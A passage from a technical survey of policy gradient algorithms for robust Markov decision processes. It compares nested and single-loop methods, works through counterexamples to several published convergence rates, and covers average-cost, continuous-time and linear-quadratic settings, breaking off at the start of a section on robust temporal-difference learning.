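An inexact inner loop can move the policy away from the optimum. In the V-shaped example, the worst-case cost is 4.74 times the larger of x and 1−x, where x is the probability of action one. Suppose x is slightly above 1/2 and the tolerance is 0.5. The inner loop may then return the kernel with p = 0, whose cost is less than 0.5 below the worst-case cost. Descent under that kernel raises x, moving it away from the optimum at 1/2. This can continue until x reaches 0.553, where the two costs differ by 0.5 and the worst-case cost is 2.62, compared with 2.37 at the optimum. Beyond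 that point, only kernels with a higher p are accurate enough, and descent under the worst one lowers x again.

The damage is limited in general too. The cost under Pₜ is never above Φ, and adding (ρ/2)‖π‖² to it makes it convex, with ρ as in the Moreau envelope. For every policy π′, therefore,

Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(πₜ) + ⟨gₜ, π′ − πₜ⟩ − (ρ/2)‖π′ − πₜ‖² − εₜ.

An exact subgradient satisfies the same inequality without εₜ. Carrying the extra term through the earlier argument for the Moreau envelope M gives

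M(πₜ₊₁) ≤ M(πₜ) − (η/2)‖∇M(πₜ)‖² + ρη²L² + 2ρηεₜ.

If we add up these inequalities over T steps of size η = δ/√T, for a constant δ, the smallest ‖∇M‖² is at most a multiple of 1/√T plus 4ρ times the average tolerance. Under the rule εₜ₊₁ ≤ γεₜ, the tolerances add up to at most ε₀/(1−γ), so their average is at most of order 1/√T if ε₀ ≤ √T, which is the condition Wang, Ho and Petrik use. If Φ is subgradient-dominant, the best policy visited is then within ε of optimal after order ε⁻⁴ steps.

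The kinks in Φ are enough to explain this slow rate, since the best proved rate with exact subgradients is also ε⁻⁴, though Wang, Ho and Petrik attribute it to the need to control inner errors.

The tolerance rule is stricter than the bound requires. At γ = 0.9, the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 38,000 over 100 policy steps. Meeting it takes little extra compute if the inner loop is robust Bellman iteration, which shrinks the error by a factor of γ with every sweep. For projected ascent on the kernel, however, the proved number of inner steps grows as 1/εₜ², so by the hundredth policy step it has grown by a factor of 1.4 billion. A constant tolerance of order 1/√T would avoid this growth and still give the same ε⁻⁴ rate. The rule saves time in the early steps, when the tolerance is loose. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who use the same schedule in a later method, report that it made their experiments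 much faster.

The algorithm can also return a bad policy, because it picks the one with the lowest recorded cost J(πₜ, Pₜ) even though it recorded the early costs at loose tolerances. If the V-shaped example starts at x = 0 with a tolerance of 5, the inner loop may return the kernel with p = 1, under which the starting policy has zero cost. The algorithm will then choose this policy over every later one, although its true worst-case cost is 4.74, the highest possible. Evaluating all candidate policies again at one tight tolerance before choosing fixes this problem.

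Wang, Ho and Petrik tested the method on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs with specified numbers of states, actions and possible next states. They ran 50 instances at each of three problem sizes and computed the true optimum by robust value iteration. The gap between the algorithm's cost and the optimum fell to zero for sa-rectangular sets, and they report similar results for s-rectangular sets. These tests support the method where dominance holds or probably holds, but they could not have revealed the failure on general compact sets because all the Garnet sets were rectangular.

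### Smoothing the maximum

Another way to deal with kinks is to remove them. Wang and Zou do this for R-contamination, where the only kink comes from the maximum over states in the support function. They first prove that ordinary subgradient descent with diminishing steps converges to an optimal policy, but they give no rate. To get one, they replace max V by

LSE(V) = (1/ω) log Σₛ exp(ωV(s)),

where ω > 0 sets the sharpness. LSE, short for log-sum-exp, is differentiable everywhere and lies between max V and max V + log|S|/ω. It can never change by more than the largest change in V, so the smoothed Bellman equation is still a γ-contraction. Wang and Zou avoid the more familiar softmax average, which weights each V(s) by its exponential, because it can destroy the contraction.

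Each intervention by the adversary now adds up to log|S|/ω to the cost, and the expected discounted number of interventions is γR/(1−γ). The smoothed cost J_ω therefore satisfies

J ≤ J_ω ≤ J + γR/(1−γ) · log|S|/ω.

It is an upper bound on the true worst-case cost, so smoothing makes the method slightly too pessimistic and never too optimistic.

In the gradient, a weighted average replaces the single worst state. With G(s) again denoting the effects of a policy change along a nominal run from s, now computed with the smoothed Q-values,

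∇J_ω = Σₛ μ(s)G(s) + γR/(1−γ) · Σₛ q(s)G(s),  with q(s) proportional to exp(ωV_ω(s)).

The sharpness ω matters in the earlier two-state example (R = 0.1, γ = 0.9), where the bad state's value under the all-safe policy is 0.95 above the good state's. At ω = 1, the bad state gets only 72% of the weight, and the computed cost from the good state is 1.65 instead of 1.355. The computed slope is closer, at 0.97 instead of 0.945. At ω = 10, the good state's weight is below 0.0001 and both errors are negligible.

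The price of a sharper approximation is a gradient that changes faster. Wang and Zou show that the gradient of J_ω changes by at most L_ω times the distance moved, where L_ω grows in proportion to ω. Projected gradient descent with steps of size 1/L_ω lowers the cost at each step by an amount proportional to the squared size of the step's gradient, divided by L_ω. Since the total decrease is limited, the smallest gradient over T steps has size of order √(L_ω/T), and gradient dominance turns this into a bound of the same order on the excess cost. Accuracy ε then takes on the order of L_ω/ε² steps. To keep the bias within ε, Wang and Zou set

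ω = 2γR log|S| / ((1−γ)ε),

which makes L_ω of order 1/ε and the number of steps of order ε⁻³. With 10 states, R = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ω is about 41. If R = 0, there is nothing to smooth and the rate is ε⁻².

Their dominance inequality for J_ω contains an additional error of γR/(1−γ) · 2log|S|/ω. A different argument avoids this error. Suppose an adversary chooses a distribution q over landing states to maximize Σ q(s)V(s) plus 1/ω times the entropy of q. The maximum is LSE(V), and only one q attains it, so every policy has a unique worst model, and J_ω is gradient-dominant with the same constant as an ordinary MDP. The bias then enters only when we compare J_ω with J. This does not change the ε⁻³ rate, but it confirms that the 2026 counterexample does not affect the result.

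For a policy table, however, R-contamination does not need a robust algorithm at all. Wang, Ho and Petrik point out that the problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. Let U be the policy's value function under the nominal model with discount γ(1−R). Substituting into the robust Bellman equation shows that the robust value function is

V(s) = U(s) + γR/(1−γ) · max over s′ of U(s′).

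An ordinary MDP has a policy that minimises U in every state at once, so that policy also minimises its maximum over states. In the two-state example, we could run ordinary policy gradient with a discount of 0.81 and get the robust optimum. The slower ε⁻³ rate therefore comes from the smoothing method, not the problem. Using ordinary policy gradient this way can fail for a neural network or any other restricted policy class, because lowering U in the worst state may then raise it elsewhere. Wang and Zou's gradient still applies there, but their rate is proved only for tabular policies.

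Wang and Zou compared robust and ordinary policy gradient on two Garnet problems (12 states with 6 actions, and 20 states with 10 actions) and on Taxi, a standard grid world in which a taxi delivers passengers. They estimated each policy's worst-case performance 30 times. The two methods matched at R = 0, and the robust one did much better for R > 0. The Garnet result is weaker evidence than it looks because, by their description, every state offers an action with the full reward of 1 (action one in the first state and action two in the others). A policy that takes these actions earns the maximum under every kernel, so it is optimal with or without an adversary, and the gap between the methods can only reflect how far training had progressed. In a separate test on the smaller Garnet problem, smoothing with ω = 1 performed poorly, and larger values of ω came close to the unsmoothed method.

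### Mirror descent, one state at a time

Policy mirror descent removes the visit weights from the policy's step, as Transition Mirror Ascent does for the adversary. In every state it sets

πₜ₊₁(·|s) = the distribution p that minimises ηₜ Σₐ p(a)Qₜ(s,a) + B(p, πₜ(·|s)),

where B is again a Bregman divergence. If B is the KL divergence, the update multiplies each action's probability by exp(−ηₜQₜ(s,a)) and rescales the row. If B is half the squared Euclidean distance, the method subtracts ηₜQₜ(s,a) and projects. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the Euclidean version as identical to Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient, but it only matches if the latter uses a separate step size for each state.

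For sa-rectangular sets, this update fits the robust Bellman equation exactly. Let Vₜ be the robust value function of πₜ and Qₜ its robust action-value function. For the new policy, one substitution of Vₜ into the robust Bellman equation gives Σₐ πₜ₊₁(a|s)Qₜ(s,a). The update never makes this larger than Vₜ(s), so further substitutions can only lower it, and the new policy's value is no higher in any state. The update also does nearly as well as switching to the optimal policy π⋆ would, with a shortfall of at most B(π⋆(·|s), πₜ(·|s))/ηₜ. For the Euclidean version, B is at most 1, and therefore

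max over s of [Vₜ₊₁(s) − V⋆(s)] ≤ γ · max over s of [Vₜ(s) − V⋆(s)] + 1/ηₜ.

If the step sizes grow geometrically by a factor above 1/γ, each step multiplies the error by about γ, as in robust Bellman iteration. With an infinite step size, the update puts all the probability on the action with the lowest Qₜ, so the method becomes robust policy iteration. The convergence proof does not require a starting distribution that covers every state, because the update does not depend on how often the policy visits each state.

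Li, Zhao and Lan developed this approach in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022). According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, Li, Zhao and Lan's analysis gives a linear rate, so the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows only with log(1/ε). They also say the analysis requires an sa-rectangular uncertainty set and exact robust Q-values at every step.

Large steps need those Q-values for every action, because kernels that are equally bad for the current policy can give different Q-values for actions it never takes. Suppose the policy chooses between a safe action that costs 0.5 and two gambles whose costs the adversary can set anywhere between 0 and 1. If the policy always takes the first gamble, a kernel in which that gamble costs 1 and the other costs 0 is an exact worst case. A large step then moves all the probability to the second gamble. The worst-case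 kernel found for the new policy may reverse the costs, which moves the policy back. The policy can keep alternating between the gambles and never try the safe action, which would halve its worst-case cost. Robust Bellman iteration avoids this problem because it computes the support function for every action.

### Faster rates that do not hold

Wang, Xu and colleagues extend mirror descent beyond sa-rectangular sets. They state that their Double-Loop Robust Policy Mirror Descent, with the same shrinking tolerances, needs order 1/ε policy steps on any compact uncertainty set. For 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a small initial tolerance, their bound is about 21,000 steps. They also state a linear rate for s-rectangular sets when the inner loop is exact. Both results require the step size to grow at every step by a factor of at least M/(1−γ), which is at least 10 when γ = 0.9. Here M ≥ 1 is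 the largest mismatch between visits and starting probabilities.

Such steps fail on the V-shaped example, which is s-rectangular. Suppose the method starts at x = 0 with the Euclidean divergence and a step size of 3. The worst kernel sends action two to the bad state, so action one's Q-value is lower by 0.9, and the update moves x to 1. The adversary then switches to p = 1, and the next update moves x back to 0. Larger steps produce the same cycle. Every policy the method visits has a worst-case cost of 4.74, twice the minimum, so neither the 1/ε rate nor the linear rate can be right.

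The proof of the 1/ε rate contains an error. It bounds the change in expected Q-value, Σₐ (πₜ₊₁(a|s) − πₜ(a|s))Qₜ(s,a), from below by 1/(1−γ) times the sum of the changes in the action probabilities. That sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to one both before and after the update. The change in expected Q-value is negative whenever the update shifts probability towards actions with lower Q-values, so the bound fails whenever the update improves the policy. This error is separate from the one in the 2023 dominance proof.

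Wang, Xu and colleagues remark that Li, Zhao and Lan's analysis seemed hard to extend to s-rectangular sets, and the V-shaped example suggests why. A policy's Q-values describe the adversary's response to that policy, but an s-rectangular adversary may respond to a new mix of actions by changing all their transition probabilities together. Dynamic programming handles this by solving a small minimax problem in each state, choosing action probabilities that account for the adversary's response. A gradient method can instead take short steps and converge at the slower ε⁻⁴ rate. Wang, Xu and colleagues also mention a 2023 algorithm by Kumar and coauthors with a 1/ε rate for s-rectangular sets, but it assumes that the worst-case cost is smooth, which rules out kinks like the one in the V.

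With softmax policies, the gradient can be tiny even when the cost is far from optimal. Wang, Xu and colleagues state that gradient descent with a constant step size of (1−γ)³/8 still reaches accuracy ε in on the order of 1/ε steps on any compact uncertainty set, provided the worst kernel is computed exactly at each step. Their proof uses the same kind of lemma as Bossens and Nitanda's later paper and has the same gap, which is that the constant in the rate may depend on the starting point.

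The stated result is also false for some sets. In the three-state example, softmax descent that starts close enough to the always-a₂ policy converges to it. The worst kernel depends on which of s₁ and s₂ has the higher probability of a₁. Under that kernel, the higher probability falls much faster than the lower one rises. Even in the V-shaped example, x keeps crossing 1/2 when the step size is constant. The error is tiny at this step size, but it does not shrink to zero as the stated rate requires.

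### Average cost

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the long-run cost per step. For a fixed policy and kernel, let d(s) now be the long-run fraction of time in state s. The average cost g and the relative values h(s), which measure how much worse than average it is to start in s, satisfy

g + h(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [c(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)h(s′)].

For a tabular policy, the gradient is d(s) times the bracketed term, which replaces Q(s,a). The performance comparison also carries over. A policy's excess cost equals its mistakes in each state, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits that state in the long run.

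Without discounting, the starting distribution no longer guarantees that d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), so the dynamics must keep returning the system to every state under every policy and kernel. The Bellman equation also loses its factor γ, so control of errors depends instead on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Slow mixing therefore has a similar effect to a discount factor close to 1.

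In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda credit Sun and colleagues' *Policy Optimization for Robust Average Reward MDPs* (2024) with a linear rate for rectangular uncertainty sets. They credit *Provable Policy Gradient for Robust Average-Reward MDPs Beyond Rectangularity* (2025) with an ε⁻⁴ rate for non-rectangular sets.

The counterexample to dominance also applies to average costs. Any discounted problem can be turned into an average-cost problem by restarting the system from μ with probability 1−γ at each step. The long-run visit frequencies then equal the discounted ones, so the average cost is 1−γ times the discounted cost for every policy and kernel. If μ covers every state, the system also keeps returning to all of them. In the restarted three-state example, the always-a₂ policy has an average cost of 0.0505 and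 is still a strict local minimum, while the always-a₁ policy has an average cost of 0.01. An ε⁻⁴ guarantee of reaching the global optimum therefore cannot hold for every non-rectangular set, even when the system mixes well. This counterexample does not arise for sa-rectangular sets.

### Continuous time

Veeravalli and colleagues consider systems whose state x moves according to a differential equation,

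dx/dt = f₀(t, x, u) + f_ξ(t, x, u),

where u is the policy's action, f₀ is the nominal dynamics and the adversary chooses ξ from a compact set. The cost is an integral over a fixed period from 0 to H plus a final cost at time H. There is no discounting. The fixed end time keeps the total finite, and in discrete steps the problem becomes an undiscounted MDP with a limited number of steps. A long period can still cause trouble, because small differences between trajectories may grow exponentially with time.

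One of their methods for computing gradients solves a second equation backwards in time for the adjoint y(t), which measures how much the remaining cost changes if the state at time t shifts slightly. At the final time, y equals the gradient of the final cost with respect to the state, and its earlier values follow from the dynamics. The gradient of the cost with respect to ξ is then the integral over time of y(t) times the effect of ξ on dx/dt.

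We can check this on a system with x(0) = 1, dx/dt = (ξ − θ)x and final cost x(H). The policy controls the damping θ and the adversary controls ξ. The solution is x(t) = e^((ξ−θ)t), and the adjoint is y(t) = e^((ξ−θ)(H−t)). Their product is e^((ξ−θ)H) at every time, so the derivative of the final cost with respect to ξ is H·e^((ξ−θ)H). Differentiating the cost directly gives the same result. The derivative with respect to θ is the same with the opposite sign, so one backward pass gives both players' gradients.

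Veeravalli and colleagues state a linear convergence rate for a double loop that solves the adversary's problem nearly exactly before each policy step. They acknowledge the 2026 counterexample and say they rely on separate dominance conditions for the policy and the adversary. Such conditions are not enough by themselves. In the three-state example, the cost is gradient-dominant under each kernel and the adversary only has to compare two kernels, yet descent gets stuck because the worst kernel keeps switching. Their analysis also limits how much the transition kernel can change between successive adversary updates, and the guarantee must depend on this or another assumption to rule out such switching. The limit may be hard to satisfy when two very different kernels tie for worst.

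### Which guarantees still stand

The stated rates count the policy steps needed to reach accuracy ε and exclude the work of the inner loop. The last column accounts for the 2026 correction and the separate errors in the mirror descent results.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Policy class | Inner oracle | Stated rate | Does the guarantee stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient, Wang, Ho and Petrik | Any compact set | Table | Near-worst kernel, tolerance shrinking by γ | ε⁻⁴ | Not in general. For sa- and r-rectangular sets, yes for the best policy visited. No published proof for s-rectangular sets |
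| Smoothed robust policy gradient, Wang and Zou | R-contamination | Table | Exact smoothed values | ε⁻³ | Yes |
| Robust mirror descent, Li, Zhao and Lan | sa-rectangular | Table | Exact robust Q-values | log(1/ε) | Yes |
| Double-Loop Robust Policy Mirror Descent, Wang, Xu and colleagues | Any compact set | Table | Near-worst kernel, tolerance shrinking by γ | 1/ε | No, and it also fails on the V-shaped example |
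| The same method | s-rectangular | Table | Exact worst kernel | log(1/ε) | Only for sa-rectangular sets with robust Q-values for all actions |
| The same method | Any compact set | Softmax | Exact worst kernel | 1/ε | No, and the proof has a gap for rectangular sets too |
| Continuous-time double loop, Veeravalli and colleagues | Compact set of dynamics parameters | General, with Lipschitz conditions | Near-worst dynamics | log(1/ε) | Not directly affected, but depends on limits to how much the adversary's kernel changes between updates |

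## Algorithms that update policy and adversary together

A nested method must run its inner loop before each policy update, even though the worst kernel often changes very little after a short policy step. These repeated inner solves can dominate the running time. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) counts projections onto the uncertainty set. A nested method with projected ascent as its inner loop needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ projections, while a method that updates the policy and the kernel once each per iteration needs on the order of ε⁻⁴. At ε = 0.1, the nested method needs a hundred times as many, ignoring constants.

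Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest way to avoid solving the inner maximization. It alternates between one gradient step on the policy to lower the cost and one on the kernel to raise it. Because the kernel may be far from the worst one for the current policy, the policy step need not follow a subgradient of the worst-case cost Φ.

### Descent-ascent on xy

The standard example of failure is the function f(x, y) = xy, where one player picks x to make f small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The derivative of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so simultaneous steps of size η give

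x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx.

With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the players move away from the solution.

| Step | x | y | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.5 | 1.56 |

The step (−ηy, ηx) is at right angles to the current position (x, y), so by Pythagoras the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η² with each step. A smaller η slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant and the players circle the solution forever.

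Robust MDPs contain this game. In the V-shaped example, x is the probability of action one and p is the adversary's unknown number. If p can take any value between 0 and 1, the cost is

J(x, p) = 2.37 + 9.47 (x − ½)(p − ½),

which is xy with its centre moved to (½, ½). The limits on x and p stop the players from spiralling off to infinity. With small, equal step sizes, they end up circling just inside those limits, and x swings between about 0 and 1. At either end, the policy's worst-case cost is twice the minimum, so the result depends on when training happens to stop.

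Averaging all the policies visited would work here because the solution is at the centre of the loop. But Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) warn in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that the analysis of averaging relies on a cost that is convex for one player and concave for the other. With several states, the cost of a robust MDP has neither property, and the average of two good policy tables can be a bad policy.

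### Smoothing both players

Lin and colleagues prevent the circling by tying each player to a slowly moving anchor. Let π̄ be the policy's anchor and P̄ the kernel's. The method replaces the cost by

Z(π, P) = J(π, P) + (r₁/2)‖π − π̄‖² − (r₂/2)‖P − P̄‖².

Both players pay for moving away from their anchors. The weights r₁ and r₂ must be large enough to make Z convex in the policy and concave in the kernel. Each iteration then has three steps:

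1. Move π down the gradient of Z and project it back onto the valid policies.
2. Move P up the gradient of Z, using the new π, and project it back onto the uncertainty set.
3. Move π̄ a fraction β of the way towards π, and P̄ a fraction α of the way towards P.

For xy, with anchors fixed at (x̄, ȳ) and r₁ = r₂ = r, the smoothed game has a single solution, whose distance from (0, 0) is r/√(r² + 1) times that of the anchors, or 0.71 times at r = 1. Moving the anchors towards this solution therefore also moves them closer to (0, 0), the solution of the original game. The method takes only one step on the smoothed game per iteration, which is enough here. With r = 1, step sizes of 0.5 and α = β = 0.5, the distance from (0, 0) is 1.12 after the first step, 0.83 after the fourth and 0.59 after the eighth. With plain descent-ascent, the distance after eight steps is 2.44.

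For robust MDPs, Lin and colleagues assume bounded costs, a convex s-rectangular uncertainty set, and a finite mismatch between the state-visitation and starting distributions. They call a pair (π, P) of policy and transition kernel ε-stationary if neither player's gradient, adjusted for the constraints on policies and kernels, has norm greater than ε. They prove that at least one of K iterations produces a pair that is stationary to within a constant times K^(−1/4), so accuracy ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations.

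The rate comes from choosing β to balance two errors. The proof has two cases, with errors of order √β and 1/√(Kβ). A large β moves the anchor quickly and makes the first error large, while a small β makes the second large because the anchor has not moved far enough after K iterations. Choosing β = 1/√K makes both equal to K^(−1/4). At K = 10,000, β is 0.01 and the error is 0.1 times a constant.

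The proof relies on the adversary's version of gradient dominance, which holds for convex rectangular sets. This condition replaces the concavity that earlier proofs for such methods required.

### Whether the 2026 correction affects the guarantee

To show that a stationary pair gives a good policy, Lin and colleagues use the inequality that bounds a policy's excess cost by the gradient of the Moreau envelope. For its proof, they cite two papers, one by Wang, Ho and Petrik and one by Li, Kuhn and Sutter. Wang, Ho and Petrik's proof is one of the two in which Kitamura and colleagues describe errors. The three-state counterexample does not refute the inequality for Lin and colleagues' sets, because its two kernels form neither a convex nor a rectangular set. But the s-rectangular case is still open, so the global guarantee, as published, depends on an inequality without a valid published proof.

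The guarantee can be rescued without that inequality, by an argument that does not appear in the paper. Let G_π be the largest first-order decrease in cost available to the policy while P is fixed, and G_P the largest first-order increase available to the adversary while π is fixed. Ordinary gradient dominance applies to each player separately:

J(π, P) − min over π′ of J(π′, P) ≤ D·G_π,
Φ(π) − J(π, P) ≤ D·G_P.

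Adding the two lines cancels J(π, P). The minimum that remains is at most Φ(π⋆), because the optimal robust policy π⋆ costs no more under P than under its own worst kernel. Therefore

Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ D (G_π + G_P).

A nearly stationary pair therefore contains a nearly optimal policy, and the ε⁻⁴ rate still holds for convex s-rectangular sets. Unlike in the earlier failure, both players are stationary at the same kernel P. In the three-state example, the policy is stationary only with respect to an average of two gradients, and no kernel in the set produces that average.

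We can also use this inequality to choose which policy to return. The algorithm returns one of its anchor policies at random, but the theorem guarantees only that at least one iteration is good. We can instead compute G_π + G_P as the algorithm runs and keep the current policy π, not its anchor, from the iteration where the sum is smallest. With 10 states, uniform starts and γ = 0.9, D is at most 100, so a sum of 0.001 guarantees that the policy's worst-case cost is within 0.1 of the minimum.

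### Letting the adversary learn faster

Another remedy is to keep plain descent-ascent but use a much larger step size for the adversary than for the policy. The adversary then stays close to its best response, so the policy updates are almost the same as if an inner loop had found the worst-case kernel.

The V-shaped example shows how large the difference must be. Suppose the policy's step size is η_x and the adversary's is η_p. For small steps, the players follow an ellipse on which η_p(x − ½)² + η_x(p − ½)² stays nearly constant. The ellipse widens until p reaches its limits of 0 and 1, which leaves x swinging around ½ by

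½ √(η_x/η_p).

With equal step sizes, x swings by a half in each direction. If the adversary's step size is 100 times the policy's, x stays between 0.45 and 0.55, and the worst-case cost never exceeds 2.61. If it is 10,000 times the policy's, the worst-case cost never exceeds 2.39, against a minimum of 2.37. Reducing the excess over the minimum tenfold therefore takes a hundredfold increase in the ratio of step sizes. If the policy had the larger step size instead, x would swing as widely as it does with equal step sizes, and only the adversary would settle near ½.

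Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this works in zero-sum Markov games, where two players act simultaneously in each state and one player's cost is the other's gain. Each player sees the state, its own actions and the resulting costs, but not the opponent's actions. Both players estimate gradients from sampled episodes and choose a random action with a small probability, which keeps the variance of the estimates bounded. Earlier results had suggested that some asymmetry would help. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Condon, which showed that two players can cycle even in simple games if each computes a best response to the other, but that play converges if one computes a best response while the other improves by policy iteration.

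For accuracy ε, their theorem sets the slow player's step size in proportion to ε^10.5 and the fast player's in proportion to ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's step size is about 32,000 times the slow player's. The number of episodes required is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the inverse of the smallest stopping probability, and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. But halving ε shrinks the slow player's step size by a factor of about 1,400, so the theorem is not a practical guide to choosing step sizes.

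The guarantee covers the slow player, whose expected worst-case cost, averaged over the policies it visits, is within ε of the best possible. A policy drawn at random from the run therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within 10ε of the best possible. The guarantee does not cover the last policy, which is the one that training code usually saves.

Extragradient methods address the circling differently. Each player takes a trial step, then makes the real step from its original position using the gradients at the trial point. On xy with η = 0.5 for both players, each iteration brings them about 10% closer to the solution. In 2021, Daskalakis and colleagues thought that extending such methods to Markov games would probably require new analysis techniques.

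### Turning a robust MDP into a game

To apply the game theorem to a robust MDP, the adversary needs a finite list of actions. Suppose the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and each state's set of transition tables is a polytope, the set of all mixtures of finitely many corner tables. The adversary's actions in each state are the corners. The policy picks an action a, the adversary picks a corner, and the next state follows the row for a in that corner's table. The adversary can produce any table in the polytope by randomising over corners. Ending the game with probability 1−γ after each step reproduces the discount, because the game is then still running after t steps with probability γᵗ.

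In the V-shaped example, the corners are p = 0 and p = 1. The adversary's probability of choosing the second corner corresponds to p, and the game has the same cost as the robust MDP for every pair of strategies. The game theorem therefore covered some robust MDPs before Lin and colleagues' method appeared, though with a far worse dependence on ε.

The number of corners can be too large to handle jointly. In a total variation ball with 10 possible next states, the adversary can move its budget of probability from any state to any other, which gives 90 corners if the nominal probabilities are large enough. For an sa-rectangular set with five actions, a joint table has an entry for every way to choose one corner per action, which is 90⁵ ≈ 5.9 billion combinations. We can avoid this by letting the adversary move after the policy, from an extra state that records s and a. It then chooses among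 90 options at a time, but the starting distribution has to cover the extra states too.

Such a game cannot represent non-rectangular uncertainty sets, because the adversary chooses independently in each state. Solving the game would instead solve the problem for a larger, rectangular set.

### Linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the control input and a disturbance, and the costs are quadratic. For fixed linear strategies, the total cost has a simple formula, so we can track training exactly. If the disturbance is pure noise, the problem is the classical linear-quadratic regulator. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) adds an adversarial disturbance to the noise and starts from a version of the problem with a soft constraint, which penalizes the adversary for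 large disturbances instead of capping their size. Unlike in a discounted MDP with bounded costs, a bad controller here can make the state grow without limit and the cost infinite.

Zhang, Hu and Başar chose linear-quadratic systems as their case study in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The danger of training the players in turn is already visible with a single state variable z. Let

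z ← z + u + δ,  with cost z² + u² − 3δ² per step.

The controller uses u = −kz and the adversary uses δ = lz. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − k + l, so the system is stable if this number lies strictly between −1 and 1. Starting from z = 1, a stable system has total cost

J(k, l) = (1 + k² − 3l²) / (1 − (1 − k + l)²).

The solution of this game is k = 0.823 and l = 0.274, with a cost of 1.823.

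Suppose training starts at k = 1, which would return the state to zero in one step without a disturbance. The adversary's best response is l = 0, because the penalty for any disturbance exceeds the gain, and the worst-case cost is 2. If the controller then optimises fully against l = 0, it becomes the ordinary regulator, with k = 0.618 and a cost of 1.618. When the adversary optimises again, J grows without bound as l approaches 0.618, where the state no longer shrinks, so two rounds of training have replaced a robust controller with one that the adversary can destabilise.

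This happens because the controller trained against an adversary that was harmless only against the previous, very cautious controller. In this example, for k between 0 and 1, the worst-case cost is finite only if k is above 0.707. The initial controller must therefore already have a finite worst-case cost. An initial controller with k = 0.5 is stable without a disturbance, but it fails once the adversary is fully trained.

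The update order matters too. If the adversary finds its best response before every controller step, and the controller takes gradient steps of size 0.05, k goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.856 and 0.835. The worst-case cost falls from 2 to 1.859, 1.830 and 1.824, which is almost the minimum. The steps also have to be small. The slope at k = 1 is 2, so a step of size 0.2 would take k to 0.6, below the limit of 0.707.

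### Choosing between nested and simultaneous updates

Lin and colleagues compared their single-loop method with Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient on eight Garnet tasks with 5 or 10 states and γ = 0.95. Both methods had the same total number of policy and kernel updates, either 500 or 1,000. The single-loop method reduced the worst-case cost faster on all eight tasks, while the double-loop method sometimes oscillated.

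The comparison favours the single loop in two ways. The nested method's inner loop ran up to 200 iterations of projected gradient ascent. If it used all 200, a budget of 1,000 updates allowed only about five policy steps. Robust Bellman iteration would have been a much faster inner loop for the half of the tasks with sa-rectangular L1 sets. Lin and colleagues also tuned the single loop more, choosing its two step sizes and two averaging rates from 225 combinations, compared with 9 combinations of step sizes for the nested method.

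The tests also use larger policy steps than the theorem allows. With five actions and γ = 0.95, the general bound on the curvature of the cost is 76,000, so the proof requires steps below 0.00001. The experiments used steps between 0.01 and 0.1. This is common in optimisation, where worst-case bounds are usually stricter than necessary, but the theorem therefore does not explain the observed speed.

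Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for the rapid early progress. They prove that outside a region around the optimum, a policy's excess cost is at least a constant times exp(distance/C), where distance is measured from the policy to that region. The proof uses the same unproved inequality as their global guarantee. Even if that inequality holds, the bound is too weak to explain a steep initial fall in cost. C is at least √(|S||A|)/(1−γ) and two policies are never more than √(2|S|) apart, so at γ = 0.95 with two or more actions, the exponential is at most 1.05.

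A separate inventory test used short formulas instead of tables for both the policy and the kernel, which makes it closer to the problems for which a single loop is attractive. With 200 to 500 states, the single-loop method was 2.4 to 15 times as fast as the nested method at reaching the cost that the nested method had reached after 15,000 updates. The true advantage is smaller if the nested method first reached that cost earlier in its run. None of the convergence theorems covers this test, because the parametric set is generally not rectangular.

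| | Nested descent | Smoothed single loop | Two-timescale descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per policy step | A full search for a near-worst kernel | Two evaluations of the current pair and one kernel projection | One sampled episode |
| Settings to tune | Policy step size, inner tolerance, inner solver | Two step sizes, two averaging rates, two smoothing weights | Two step sizes, two exploration rates |
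| Proved number of policy steps | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | Polynomial, but with extremely small steps |
| Uncertainty sets | sa- and r-rectangular | Convex s-rectangular, using the sum of the two dominance bounds | s-rectangular polytopes, through the game |
| Which policy is near-optimal | The best one visited | At least one of those visited | A typical one, on average |

Skipping the inner solve saves almost no computation when the worst kernel has a closed form, as it does for Lp balls. The single loop is more useful for s-rectangular sets whose projections are slow to compute, or for kernels too large to store as tables. In linear-quadratic problems, where a poorly timed update can destabilise the system, the extra computation in a nested method also keeps the controller safe during training.

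## Learning the robust gradient from samples

The algorithms so far use exact values and visit counts, which in practice usually have to be estimated from data. The data come from the nominal model P₀, but the robust gradient needs Q-values and visits under the worst kernel. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, call this setting "off-transition-kernel". Averaging the costs of simulated runs estimates only the nominal values.

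In actor-critic methods, a critic estimates the values from samples, and an actor uses these estimates to update the policy. If the values and the policy are both stored as tables, all the error comes from sampling.

### Robust temporal-difference learning

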